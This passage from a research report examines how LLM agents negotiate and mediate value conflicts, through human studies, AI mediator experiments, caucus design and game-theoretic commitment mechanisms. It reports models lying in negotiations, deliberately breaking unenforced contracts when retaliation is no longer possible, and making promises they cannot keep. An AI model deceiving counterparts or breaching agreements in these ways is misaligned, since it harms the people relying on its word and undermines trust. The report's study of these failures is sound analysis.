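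Among participants who reached the best possible deal, those defending a value were less satisfied with it (4.79 out of 7, compared with 5.47, a difference of 0.71 standard deviations). They also proposed more sites that neither company preferred (an average of 2.68 out of eight, compared with 1.71, a difference of 0.53 standard deviations). Such compromises spare both sides a clear defeat but give up the gains from trading. *Whatever we negotiate is not what I like* reports two similar experiments, with 176 and 310 people. In both, those defending values were again more averse to trade-offs, and in the second they also reached worse joint outcomes.

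Schuster and colleagues advised some participants to be collaborative, curious and creative. The advice raised satisfaction among those defending a value to 5.22, but they didn't propose better trades. A protocol that borrowed this advice might make people happier with an agreement without improving its terms.

Harinck and Druckman (2017), in *Do Negotiation Interventions Matter?*, compared three remedies in 127 pairs of negotiators who had a conflict over either resources or values. Before negotiating, they thought positively about the other party (other-affirmation), considered an identity they shared, considered the transaction costs, or did none of these. Joint outcomes were generally lower in the value conflict, but other-affirmation reversed this, and pairs in the value conflict did better than pairs in the resource conflict. Stressing a shared identity did not help them. With eight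 combinations and only about 16 pairs in each, the reversal is promising but far from certain. In a follow-up, *Values and interests*, they found that other-affirmation worked best when it was implicit and a mediator took a directive approach.

Another remedy is easier to write into a protocol. *Mediating value conflicts* describes experiments from the 1970s and 1980s in which the parties discussed their values in a workshop before negotiating. This helped them separate the values from the resources at stake and made the negotiation easier. The hospital's and the agency's agents could do the same in an opening phase that allows questions about principles but no offers.

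Telling the parties to compromise could backfire. Cohen et al. (2007) had people negotiate over abortion policy, some of them after an exercise that affirmed their self-worth. The exercise made people more willing to concede when the researchers had stressed staying true to one's convictions, but less willing when the researchers had stressed compromise.

### Training models to agree across values

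The prompts for LLM agents often stress compromise, and Anantaprayoon and colleagues went further by rewarding a model for reaching agreement. They wrote 1,100 dilemmas with the help of Gemini 3 Pro. In one, a therapist's client confesses to a crime for which an innocent person is in prison. For each dilemma, the model (Qwen3-14B) played one persona from one of the 25 pairs and negotiated eight times with a frozen copy of itself that played the other.

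GPT-4o-mini judged whether the two had agreed. It had to answer "yes" only if both consented to the same plan, and "no" if they agreed to disagree, postponed the decision or settled because one side gave in unwillingly. GPT-4o-mini also scored the final plan from 0 to 5 for "Collective Agency", the researchers' own goal for AI, which combines knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality. A negotiation without an agreement scored 0.

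The training method then compares each negotiation with the other seven on the same dilemma:

advantage = (score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

The model becomes more likely to write the messages that led to a positive advantage and less likely to write those that led to a negative one. Suppose seven negotiations score 4 and the eighth ends without agreement and scores 0. The average is 3.5 and the standard deviation is about 1.3, so each agreement has an advantage of about 0.4 and the failure about −2.6. An agent that refused for a good reason would receive the same penalty as one that refused out of stubbornness.

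During training, the agreement rate on test dilemmas rose from about 91 to 97 per cent, and the average number of rounds fell from 2.3 to 1.9. GPT-5.2 then compared the models' answers to 100 new conflicts. It judged the trained model's resolution better than the original model's in 63 per cent of the comparisons with a clear winner, and better than that of a version trained for Collective Agency without negotiation in 73 per cent. The version trained without negotiation did worse than the original, so teaching a model a worthy goal doesn't necessarily make it better at settling conflicts.

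It's unclear how much the negotiation contributed, because the researchers did not test its effect separately from that of practising on dilemmas. They also acknowledge that faster agreement may mean premature compromise. The scores depended heavily on the judge. When GPT-5.2 rescored 100 dialogues for Collective Agency, it gave the same score as GPT-4o-mini in only 28 cases, and the correlation between their scores was 0.24. Most importantly for the hospital, no score measured how much of each persona's concern the final agreement preserved.

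In the therapist's case, the trained model recommended guiding the client towards confessing voluntarily, and GPT-5.2 praised this as a realistic synthesis. But the two personas had agreed on the one outcome in which their principles don't conflict, and it depends on the client being willing to confess. If the client refuses, the therapist faces the original choice between confidentiality and an innocent person's freedom.

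### Does a prompted value behave like a conviction?

A language model will usually defend whichever value its prompt names, unlike people with convictions, who resist pressure to abandon them. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, on 36 scenarios that set one value against another, such as a government plan for total surveillance to prevent terrorism. The models answered from a neutral position, from one side (for example, as a security official) and from the other (for example, as a civil-rights activist).

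The researchers measured ten values in each of the ten models. In 93 of the 100 cases, the model expressed the value most strongly when its role favoured it, less strongly when its role was neutral and least strongly when its role opposed it. This is useful to an organisation that wants an agent to speak for it. But a position set by one sentence may be just as easy to remove, and agents sometimes drop their roles in long conversations. A person can also argue an assigned side in a debate without changing their own opinions.

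Some of the models' values were harder to redirect than others when the prompt cast them in a negative light. When forced to make a high-stakes choice quickly, the models tended to put more weight on security and on achieving goals, and less on pleasure. A tight deadline might therefore favour the agency's early warning over the hospital's privacy, although no agent in this experiment had an opponent.

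A model's questionnaire answers are also a poor guide to its behaviour in a dispute. All ten models gave more relative weight to tradition and concern for people close by in concrete conflicts than in abstract self-descriptions. Eight of them gave less relative weight to concern for all people and for nature. The hospital would learn more by testing its agent on a realistic request for records than by asking whether it values privacy.

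Values from training may last longer than values from a prompt. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used a psychological model of polite speech to track how open-source models balanced competing aims during the later stages of training. The largest shifts came early in this period, and the choice of base model and its pretraining data had more persistent effects than the feedback data or the alignment method. If this also holds for moral values, the base model's leanings may remain after a hospital fine-tunes an agent to protect privacy.

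But a value that lasts through training can still give way to an opponent. The national agents described earlier learned their values through fine-tuning, yet they kept only about half of their positions when they negotiated. A fair comparison of prompted and trained values would require running the same negotiation with an agent prompted to protect privacy and another trained to do so.

There is also little evidence on whether value conflicts are harder for LLM agents than resource conflicts. The hotel task would be a convenient test, since only the reasons change between its two versions. An agent that maximised its points would make the same offers in both, while one that had learned human habits from its training text might compromise too much when defending a value. An experimenter could also add a payment to an offer and see whether an agent with a non-negotiable principle became more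 hostile, as the absolutists did.

Until such tests exist, an owner with an absolute priority should rely on software that checks each deal against the owner's sealed statement, rather than on the model's convictions. The owner should also choose the principles in that statement in advance, so that the agent can't invent new ones when it is losing. Otherwise, an agent could gain an advantage by calling every preference sacred. *PieArena* used another model to judge how often each negotiator lied, and reported rates of about 40 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro, 34 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 32 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

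### When to leave a disagreement standing

Even honest agents with clear principles may find no deal that respects both sides. Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?*, argue that convergence is often the wrong goal for disputes such as the one over abortion, where each side reasons coherently from different foundations and there may be no principled middle ground. They designed a chatbot that presents its user with a serious opposing view without trying to move them towards it.

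Hohnen-Ford and colleagues base their case on the philosopher John Stuart Mill, who gave three reasons to engage with an opposing view. The view may be right, may be partly right, or may be wrong but help people understand why they believe what they do. None of these benefits requires anyone to agree. They add that a change of position is hard to interpret. Someone who moves from 7 to 4 on an opinion scale after talking to a chatbot may have reconsidered, or may be tired or deferring to a machine that sounds authoritative. The same doubt applies to an agent that gives up its assigned position.

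But Mill's argument concerns what people understand, and the hospital and the agency also have to decide what to do tonight. While the question of consent stays open, the hospital gets its way by default if it sends nothing, and the agency gets its way if it can seize the records. A protocol that permits disagreement therefore needs an interim rule that gives neither side a reason to stall.

The two agents could sign the terms they accept, such as daily counts for the whole city, and list patient consent as unresolved. Each would also record what its principle forbids, which limits it considered, and why those limits were not enough. The hospital's board and the agency's director would then have a fixed time to decide, perhaps after hearing from patients. Until they decided, hospital staff would ask patients for consent whenever the counts jumped.

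Anantaprayoon and colleagues want people to remain responsible for final decisions, especially when the stakes are high. Yet their training gives a postponed decision the same score as a failed negotiation, which discourages a model from referring hard questions to anyone. A developer could instead give justified referrals some credit. Too much credit would teach agents to refer every difficult issue, so people would need to check a sample of referrals and withhold credit when a good agreement had been available.

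## Mediators: joint sessions, private meetings and styles of intervention

The hospital's board and the agency's director won't want to settle every point on which their agents get stuck, so a conversational mediator could help the agents first. The protocol's designer must decide whether this mediator may meet each side alone and how hard it may push for a deal. Human mediators have long disagreed about both choices, which researchers have studied in real disputes.

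### What people say in private

For *The Role of Caucusing in Community Mediation*, Welton, Pruitt and McGillicuddy (1988) placed observers in 51 hearings at a dispute centre in western New York, where trained volunteers mediated quarrels between neighbours, relatives and former friends. The observers classified each statement as they heard it. Mediators decided whether to hold a caucus, and 32 of the 49 hearings with usable recordings included at least one with each side. The table compares the joint and private parts of 27 or 28 of these hearings.

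| Share of the speaker's statements containing | Joint session | Caucus |
|---|---|---|
| A hostile question | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| Swearing or an angry display | 3.1% | 1.1% |
| A new proposal from a disputant | 3.2% | 5.6% |
| A mediator's request for a new proposal | 7.4% | 12.1% |
| Criticism of the opponent's character | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| Self-praise | 3.2% | 6.7% |

In private meetings, people were less openly hostile and suggested more solutions, but with nobody there to contradict them, they also praised themselves and criticised their opponents more. They kept giving the mediator information throughout the hearing, whereas in joint sessions the share of statements containing information fell from 58 per cent in the first third to 33 per cent in the last.

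The mediators also praised both sides' positions about equally often in joint sessions, but in private meetings they praised the complainant's position about three times as often as the other side's, whichever side was in the room. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and the complainants may have had stronger cases.

Welton and colleagues give four reasons why a caucus might help. The opponent isn't there to provoke anger, or to hear a tentative offer and hold the speaker to it. The mediator can show sympathy without appearing to take sides. A disputant alone with the mediator also can't wait for the other person to think of a solution. But the researchers couldn't show whether caucuses led to better agreements, because many disputants refused to fill in questionnaires and were hard to reach months later.

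Timing may explain part of the difference in hostility. Hearings usually began with both sides telling their stories in a joint session, when tempers were highest.

### Why mediated cases are hard to compare

Mediators tend to call a caucus when talks are going badly. In the hearings that included a caucus, only 1.3 per cent of disputants' early statements contained a new proposal, compared with 5.4 per cent in the hearings that stayed joint throughout. A simple comparison of settlement rates could therefore make caucuses look harmful even if they had no effect.

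Suppose 100 disputes are mild and 100 are bitter, and that 80 per cent of the mild ones and 40 per cent of the bitter ones settle whatever the mediator does. If mediators hold caucuses in 20 of the mild disputes and 80 of the bitter ones, 48 of the 100 disputes with a caucus will settle, compared with 72 of the 100 without. The caucus appears to lower the settlement rate by 24 percentage points, though it has no effect. If mediators instead hold caucuses mostly in mild disputes, the same settlement rates make the caucus look helpful.

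*Caucus with Care* analysed 1,381 labour and family mediations in the Netherlands and found that private meetings before the first joint session improved settlements when mediators used them to build rapport. For labour disputes, it advises mediators to use these meetings to establish trust, not to encourage settlement proposals. Private meetings during the mediation had a much weaker effect, reducing personal conflict in family cases but not in labour cases.

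Dutch mediators were least likely to hold the early meetings when conflict was high, so they may have held them mostly in cases that would have gone well anyway. The researchers' adjustments may not have fully removed that difference. However, the researchers report that the meetings reduced conflict in the difficult cases where mediators used them.

American mediators have been moving away from joint sessions. *The Initial Mediation Session* (Wissler and Hinshaw, 2022) cites a survey in which 45 per cent of private mediators regularly began with both sides together, down from 80 per cent when they started their careers. Supporters of joint sessions argue that meeting face to face humanises the opponent and lets each side know that the other has heard it.

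*Comparing Joint Session and Caucus Outcomes* (Wissler and Hinshaw, 2024) uses reports from over 1,000 mediators of civil and family cases in eight states. Cases that began in joint session differed from those that began in caucus (private meetings) on several intermediate outcomes, especially in civil disputes. But final outcomes hardly depended on whether the disputants had spent any time together. Most of the differences shrank or disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the type of case, the mediator and how much the participants had discussed the substance of the dispute.

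If sitting together makes people discuss more, adjusting for discussion removes part of the benefit of sitting together. The results still suggest that a designer should worry less about whether the parties sit together than about whether they discuss the substance. Experiments with LLM agents can avoid the selection problem by assigning caucuses at random and running the same dispute with and without them.

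### What mediators do and what follows

An American Bar Association task force reviewed 47 studies of mediators' actions. Its *Report of the Task Force on Research on Mediator Techniques* (Wissler, 2017) concludes that no type of action had consistent effects. *2017 Report of the ABA Section of Dispute Resolution Task Force* (Wissler, 2018) counts the findings for each type. The table gives the numbers of negative, no-effect and positive findings, in that order.

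| Mediator's action | Settlement and related outcomes | Disputants' views and relationships |
|---|---|---|
| Pressing or directing the parties | 5 / 14 / 11 | 6 / 6 / 1 |
| Recommending, suggesting or evaluating | 2 / 21 / 19 | 8 / 12 / 7 |
| Asking the parties for solutions | 0 / 2 / 4 | 0 / 3 / 2 |
| Addressing emotions and relationships | 2 / 4 / 4 | 0 / 5 / 8 |
| Trying to reduce hostility | 2 / 2 / 2 | Not studied |
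| Building trust, showing empathy, praising | 2 / 5 / 7 | 0 / 2 / 2 |
| Structuring the issues and agenda | 1 / 4 / 7 | 1 / 1 / 2 |
| Caucus before mediation | 1 / 1 / 3 | 2 / 1 / 2 |
| Caucus during mediation | 1 / 7 / 3 | 4 / 5 / 2 |

Asking the parties for their own solutions is the only action with no negative findings in either column, although few studies examined it. Pressing the parties often raised settlement rates but almost never improved how they felt about the process or each other. Recommending or evaluating also raised settlement rates in many studies and had mixed effects on the parties' views.

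Caucuses during mediation generally made settlement more likely in disputes between employers and unions, and made no difference in other disputes. People who spent more time in caucus were also more likely to return to court to enforce the agreement. This may be another selection effect, since mediators probably separate people who distrust each other.

These counts weight weak and careful studies equally, and a small study may find no effect because it had too few cases to detect one. Every study involved people meeting in person. For LLM agents, the counts are mainly useful for choosing what to test. One rule that would be easy to try is requiring the mediator to ask each agent for two possible solutions before offering one of its own.

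### Mediators with leverage

*Mediating International Crises* (Wilkenfeld, Young and colleagues, 2006) distinguishes three styles of mediation. In facilitation, the mediator helps the parties communicate. In formulation, the mediator proposes agreements, and in manipulation, the mediator uses rewards or sanctions. Carter used manipulation at Camp David when he offered American aid.

In *Mediating International Crises*, Wilkenfeld, Asal and colleagues (2003) had people negotiate simulated crises in the laboratory, with and without a mediator. Those with a mediator were more likely to reach agreement, finished sooner and were more satisfied with the outcome. Manipulative mediators were more likely to produce favourable outcomes than mediators who could only facilitate.

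Beardsley, Biswas and colleagues (2006) examined crises from 1918 to 2001 in *Mediation Style and Crisis Outcomes*. Manipulation, in which the mediator uses rewards or threats, had the strongest effect on whether the parties signed a formal agreement, while facilitation did the most to bring about a lasting reduction in tension. Rewards and threats can get the parties to sign without changing what they want, and the effect may fade once the mediator leaves.

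If the funder of the data link mediated between the hospital and the agency, it could offer to pay for privacy software once they reached a deal. The offer would change the stakes as well as the protocol, so a better result wouldn't show that mediation had helped. The offer could also backfire if the hospital regards consent as sacred, because in the surveys of Israelis and Palestinians, added payments made moral absolutists angrier.

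### An AI mediator in the jersey dispute

In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, James Hale and Jonathan Gratch compared AI mediators with human ones in the jersey dispute from *KODIS*. In each of 164 disputes, a person played the seller and GPT-4o played the buyer. Each dispute had an AI mediator, a human mediator or none. The human mediators were recruits from an online research platform, not professionals, and they could earn more by helping the two sides find a mutually beneficial deal.

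Both kinds of mediator had instructions to let the parties settle the dispute themselves where possible, but to step in if the conversation became hostile, reached a deadlock or showed signs of misunderstanding. They could also respond to unreasonable demands or a request for help. After each message, GPT-5 mini rated the need to intervene from one to ten. If the rating was above seven, the larger GPT-5 wrote a message in the shared chat.

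| Mediator | Disputes | Walk-aways | Impasse rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 26 | 47.3% |
| None | 59 | 32 | 54.2% |
| Novice human | 50 | 29 | 58.0% |

The differences in impasse rates were not statistically significant (p = 0.53), but the study was too small to rule out a useful effect. The data are compatible with an AI mediator lowering the impasse rate by about 25 percentage points or raising it by about 11, compared with no mediator.

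The AI had a clearer effect on sellers' emotions. GPT-4.1 scored each seller's messages for several emotions, and Hale and Gratch added together the scores for anger, fear and sadness. The average total fell from 0.24 just before an AI mediator's message to 0.18 just after it. It did not fall significantly after a human mediator's message. These emotions might also fade without mediation, so they checked the unmediated disputes at the points where GPT-5 mini would have intervened, and found no significant fall there either.

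Anger and fear contributed most to this result. GPT-4.1's anger scores agreed moderately with people's ratings (a correlation of 0.58), but its fear scores hardly agreed (0.03), so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Even with calmer sellers, nearly half of the disputes with an AI mediator ended with one side walking away.

The AI and human mediators intervened about equally often, averaging 7.1 and 6.2 messages per dispute, respectively. But the AI suggested a trade at 38 per cent of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7 per cent for the humans. Its suggestions were also more specific. For example, it proposed that the buyer either return the jersey for a full refund or keep it for a partial one, with both sides updating their reviews. One human mediator said only that both sides would "have to make some compromises".

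To see whether these suggestions led to better deals, the researchers measured each dispute's integrative potential. They treated each side's points for the issues as a list of numbers, **x** for the buyer and **y** for the seller:

integrative potential = 1 − (**x** · **y**) / (|**x**| |**y**|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of the two sides' points on each issue. The bottom is the product of the lengths of the two lists of points, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The measure is 0 if both sides have the same priorities and 1 if each cares only about issues the other doesn't care about. In the earlier example, the hospital gave its four issues 10, 40, 30 and 20 points, and the agency gave them 40, 10, 20 and 30. The top is 2,000 and the bottom is 3,000, so the integrative potential is 1 − 2,000/3,000, or about 0.33.

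As integrative potential rose, the two sides' combined score increased more with an AI mediator than with a human one, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056). A walk-away counted as zero points, so the result may partly reflect more agreements rather than better ones. The experiment also didn't test whether the trade suggestions caused the improvement.

The mediators could see how many points each side had given to every issue. A real mediator would have to learn these priorities from the parties, who might conceal or exaggerate them. The AI's advantage may therefore lie in using known priorities well, and the experiment doesn't show that it can discover them.

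Sellers also faced an unusually difficult opponent, a GPT-4o buyer. More than half of the unmediated disputes ended in impasse, compared with about 18 per cent in *KODIS*, where people played both sides. The results may not apply to disputes between two people or between two newer LLM agents.

A mediator can also calm the tone of an exchange without reducing the disagreement. In *From Moderation to Mediation*, Li, Alnaibari and colleagues (2025) inserted messages from LLM mediators into hostile Reddit threads and used a small language model to simulate the users' replies. The replies contained fewer toxic words but were almost as argumentative as before.

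### When a mediator should intervene

Researchers can repeat a negotiation under different mediators when the parties are simulated. *PROMEDIATE* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) adapted six teaching exercises from Harvard Law School's Program on Negotiation, including one in which a drug company and a health insurer negotiate a contract. Claude Sonnet 4 played all the parties. Negotiations ran with either no mediator, a generic mediator or a "socially intelligent" one, and GPT-4.1 played both mediators.

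The generic mediator used simple prompts to decide when to speak and what to say. The socially intelligent mediator first looked for misunderstandings, negative emotions, faulty reasoning and poor communication, and rated how urgent they were. If the rating passed a threshold, it drafted three possible responses and sent the one it judged most likely to help. It could ask questions, evaluate the parties' positions, work on their relationship or propose solutions.

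GPT-4.1 also rated how far the parties agreed on each topic, considering their goals, understanding, terms and tone. The table shows the percentage-point rise in agreement between the first and last ten turns. Each figure is an average of 30 conversations.

| Parties' instructions | No mediator | Generic mediator | Socially intelligent mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodate the others | 18.7 | 20.1 | 22.6 |
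| Avoid contentious topics | 17.5 | 14.3 | 13.3 |
| No particular style | 11.4 | 10.9 | 11.4 |
| Compete | 6.8 | 7.0 | 10.7 |

The socially intelligent mediator helped most when the parties were competing. When they were avoiding difficult topics, they agreed more without a mediator. The mediator didn't necessarily do harm in those cases, because a good mediator may bring up a disagreement that the parties would rather ignore. If the hospital and the agency avoided the question of consent, they might score well for agreement and still have no workable deal.

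Interruptions may also hinder negotiation, because the simulated parties missed a turn whenever the mediator spoke and so had less room to bargain. The socially intelligent mediator intervened more often and responded sooner when agreement fell. But speed alone didn't help in a comparison of three models as mediators in one scenario, where Claude Sonnet 4 responded fastest and achieved a rise of only 4.7 points, while the slower o4-mini achieved 9.3.

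Liu and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 rate the quality of individual interventions. The ratings had almost no correlation (0.01) with whether agreement then improved. They suggest that competing parties often reject good advice and that useful interventions can expose disagreements before resolving them. Or GPT-4.1 may not be able to tell which interventions are useful. Either way, the hospital and the agency shouldn't choose a mediator just because another model rates its messages highly.

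### When parties are ready to give in

*Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* describes a larger simulation, based on 330 civil disputes published by China's Supreme People's Court. The researchers ran more than 14,000 mediations, mostly with DeepSeek-V3. Each followed the procedure described earlier, in which the parties bargain over the mediator's draft, and succeeded only if every party accepted the draft. The table shows the results when all parties in a dispute received the same instructions. Satisfaction and consensus are scored out of 100.

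| Parties' instructions | Success rate | Satisfaction | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| No particular style | 82% | 54.8 | 71.0 |
| Collaborate | 99% | 61.1 | 76.3 |
| Compromise | 99% | 58.7 | 75.3 |
| Accommodate the others | 97% | 53.4 | 75.5 |
| Avoid conflict | 37% | 44.7 | 60.8 |
| Compete | 11% | 35.0 | 33.0 |

Accommodating parties almost always accepted the result, but they were slightly less satisfied than parties with no particular style, who accepted it less often. The researchers call this surface-level consensus, which is close to artificial consensus. A mediator rewarded only for signed agreements would have no reason to prevent it, and might even look for the more compliant side and press it to concede.

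The closing stage, in which the mediator writes the final solution, mattered most. In a sample of 100 disputes, mediation succeeded in 92 per cent with every stage in place, but in only 61 per cent without the closing stage. The rate was 87 per cent without opening statements and 84 per cent without the mediator's preliminary proposal. Allowing more turns of bargaining made little difference.

All the simulations had a mediator, so they can't show whether the parties would have done worse without one. The results show that a mediator may achieve little if the parties are instructed to compete. Letting competing agents revise their strategy after each turn raised the success rate from 18 to 44 per cent with another model, GLM-4-Plus, but only from 8 to 9 per cent with DeepSeek-V3.

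### A caucus for software agents

None of these experiments with AI mediators included private meetings. Hale and Gratch kept all messages in a shared conversation, as did Liu and colleagues, and the legal simulation had no caucus stage. The case for giving an LLM mediator a private channel therefore has to come from human mediation and game theory.

For AI agents, the equivalent of caucusing in separate rooms is a private thread that only the mediator and one party can read. The thread also needs its own context, which is the text a model reads before writing a reply. If the hospital's agent enters the thread with the whole quarrel in its context, it will reread the agency's threats before every reply, so it can speak freely but is still exposed to the provocation. The software could instead open the thread with a neutral summary and the hospital's sealed statement.

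The protocol must also specify what the mediator may repeat. An agent could attach one of three labels to each private message:

- **Open:** the mediator may pass it on and say who sent it.
- **Unattributed:** the mediator may use the idea but may not reveal its source.
- **Closed:** the mediator may not disclose it.

If the hospital's agent tells the mediator it could accept daily counts and labels the message "unattributed", the mediator can ask the agency about daily counts as if the idea were the mediator's own. If the agency refuses, the hospital hasn't conceded anything. Human mediators use caucuses in the same way, according to Welton and colleagues.

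Accusations should follow a different rule, because people in caucus made more claims that nobody could challenge. If the agency's agent privately says that the hospital concealed an earlier outbreak, the mediator should either disregard the claim or put it in the shared log, where the hospital can answer it. Needs and limits can stay private. Each organisation should also be able to read its own agent's private thread. Otherwise, the hospital's agent could abandon its position in caucus, and the hospital wouldn't find out until it saw the final deal.

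### Does confidentiality bring peace?

Game theory suggests that a private channel can help even if the mediator has no power and no information of its own. Suppose two sides contest 100 points and a fight destroys 30 of them. Each side is either strong or weak, and knows only its own strength. If a strong side fights a weak one, it takes the remaining 70. If they are equally strong, each gets 35.

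A strong side should refuse an even split if it knows its opponent is weak, because it would get 70 points from fighting and only 50 from the split. If it knows its opponent is strong, it should accept, because fighting would get it only 35. If it thinks its opponent is strong with probability *p*, it expects 70 − 35*p* points from fighting, so it should accept an even split if *p* is at least 57 per cent.

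A mediator that hears from each side privately can use their uncertainty about each other's strength. It sometimes recommends an even split to a strong side and a weak one, without revealing that one of them is weak. The strong side accepts because its opponent may be equally strong. To discourage weak sides from claiming to be strong, the mediator must also be willing to withdraw sometimes and let them fight.

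Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020), in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, tested a game of this kind with people. Some players sent messages about their strength directly to each other, while others sent them confidentially to a computer that followed the theoretically optimal mediation rule. Players were more honest with the computer and more willing to admit weakness, but peace was no more frequent.

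The method fails easily because it depends on a precise balance. If even a few weak players claim to be strong, a strong player offered an even split has more reason to suspect that the opponent is weak, and fighting becomes the better choice. The players lost little by departing from the theoretical strategy, but their small departures caused many more conflicts. LLM agents may calculate better than people, but they would still have to believe that the other agents were honest and that the mediator would keep their secrets.

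### Leaks and biased mediators

A single LLM mediator that reads both private threads in the same context might accidentally quote a confidential message in its next proposal, or a party could trick it into repeating what the other side said. One precaution is to run a separate copy of the mediator for each side and have a third copy, which sees only the information it may use, write the proposals. But the third copy can't find a trade that depends on confidential information.

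A mediator can reveal a secret through its answers even if it never quotes anyone. Suppose the hospital would accept any share of the $100,000 grant above a private minimum, and the agency's agent may ask the mediator whether particular offers would be enough. Each truthful answer can halve the possible range, so after seven questions the agency could know the minimum to within about $800. The mediator should therefore refuse such questions and present complete proposals to both sides at once. Each side would answer privately, and the mediator would announce a deal only if both accepted. A proposal can still reveal something about what the other side wants, but much less than repeated questioning would.

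Private meetings also make bias harder to detect, because neither side sees how the mediator treats the other. Welton and colleagues cite earlier research in which mediators tended to recommend solutions favouring the side that argued most vigorously. An LLM mediator might favour the agent that writes the longest or most confident messages. It might also favour the side it heard from last, or share the leanings of a party that runs on the same model.

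The hospital and the agency could check for this before they appoint a mediator. They would give it the same invented dispute several times, changing only which side it meets first, how fluently each side writes and which model each side uses. The needs and limits in the two private threads would stay the same. If the mediator's proposals consistently shifted towards one side when these details changed, the hospital and the agency should choose a different mediator or hold only joint meetings with this one.

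## Binding commitments: delegation, contracts and reputation

A mediator can help the hospital's and the agency's agents reach a deal, but both sides still have to carry it out. Suppose the hospital promises complete daily counts, and the agency promises to delete patients' data after 30 days. The hospital could leave out embarrassing cases, and the agency could secretly keep a copy of the data.

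The prisoner's dilemma puts numbers on this temptation. Each cell below gives the hospital's points first and the agency's second.

| | Agency keeps its promise | Agency breaks its promise |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital keeps its promise | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Hospital breaks its promise | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the agency keeps its promise, the hospital gets 3 points for cheating and 2 for honesty. If the agency cheats, the hospital gets 1 point for cheating and none for honesty. The hospital does better by cheating either way, and the agency faces the same choice, so both end up with 1 point when they could have had 2 by being honest. Even a hospital that would be content with 2 points has a reason to cheat first if it distrusts the agency, because a side that is honest alone gets nothing. Further promises don't change these numbers because they aren't binding.

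### Promises that nobody enforces

Recent models often break contracts that nobody enforces. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) had models carry out catering contracts over 11 weeks, with payments and deliveries in alternate weeks. In the main test, the other party was a program that kept its side of the deal for as long as the model did. Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol were the first to break the contract in 16 to 90 per cent of games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate when it played the customer. It typically withheld the last payment once all the food had arrived, when the supplier could no longer retaliate, as in any game with a known last round.

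The models broke easy contracts about as often as difficult ones. A preliminary analysis of their reasoning classed 94 per cent of customers' breaches as deliberate, but only 56 per cent of suppliers'. When the prompt forbade breaches or mentioned future dealings, the breach rate fell to between 3 and 13 per cent. The hospital could add such a sentence to its own agent's prompt, but it does not control the agency's.

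An agent may also break a promise because it could never have kept it. *Empty Commitments* (2026) describes agents whose replies rely on abilities they don't have. For example, the agency's agent might promise to delete records without having access to the database. A protocol could require agents to name the tool or person that will carry out each promise.

### Changing what a broken promise earns

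A delegated mediator can remove the temptation to cheat without any payments. Suppose the hospital and the agency can each hand control to a program with a published rule. If both delegate, the program keeps both promises and each side gets 2 points. If only one delegates, the program breaks that side's promise. So if the hospital delegates but the agency stays out and cheats, both get 1, and the agency would have done better by delegating too. Delegating never earns a side less than acting alone, whatever the other side does.

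The rule for a lone delegator is essential because, if the program kept the hospital's promise regardless, the agency could stay out, cheat and collect 3 points. Another option is to cancel the deal when only one side delegates. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) simulates a marketplace where agents vote on the mediator's rule. The instructions in the simulation say that cancelling prevents exploitation but may discourage agents from using the mediator.

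A contract changes the payoffs instead. Suppose a side that breaks its promise must pay the other 1.5 points. If one side is honest, the other gets 2 points for honesty but only 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 for cheating. If one side cheats, the other gets 0 + 1.5 = 1.5 points for honesty but only 1 for cheating, because the payments cancel out when both cheat. Honesty is now the better choice whatever the other side does, and the same is true for any payment above 1 point.

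If the two sides will deal with each other again, they may need neither a program nor a payment. Suppose that after every round there is a probability δ of another, and that each side keeps its promises until the other breaks one, then cheats in every later round. Two honest sides can each expect

2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2 / (1 − δ)

A side that cheats now gets 3 points once and 1 point in each later round:

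3 + δ + δ² + … = 3 + δ / (1 − δ)

Honesty is at least as good as cheating when 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, that is, when δ is at least one half. With an 80 per cent chance of another round, honesty is worth 10 points and cheating 7. But under this strategy, a single lost data file would end cooperation for good. Copying the other side's last move is more forgiving and has the same threshold in this game. The last round must also stay unknown, because otherwise both sides could reason backward from it to cheating at the start.

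Reputation extends this idea to partners who may never meet again. If other hospitals can see that the agency kept data it had promised to delete, they can refuse to trust it. But they may misread its record if it broke a deal only because its partner cheated first. A hospital that sees only the agency's own record can't tell whether the agency was retaliating or cheating unprovoked, so it may also need to know how the agency's earlier partners behaved.

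### CoopEval's comparison

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested all these mechanisms on the same six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. The models played against one another in every combination, and each combination ran three times. The tests involved more than 50,000 decisions in four games:

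- **Prisoner's dilemma:** the game above, with the same payoffs.
- **Public goods game:** three players each keep a point or put it in a shared pool, which grows by half and is split equally.
- **Traveller's dilemma:** two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both get that many points. If not, the player with the lower number gets that number plus 2, and the other gets that number minus 2, so each wants to undercut the other.
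- **Trust game:** one player decides whether to invest more money while the other decides whether to share the returns.

The models wrote the mediators' rules and the contracts. Each player proposed one design, then could vote for any number of proposals. The program chose the proposal with the most votes, breaking ties at random. Players could then delegate to the winning mediator or act alone. A contract took effect only if every player signed it. In the repeated games, the models were told there was an 80 per cent chance of another round and were shown the last three rounds.

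The table scales each game's average payoff so that 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates fully.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
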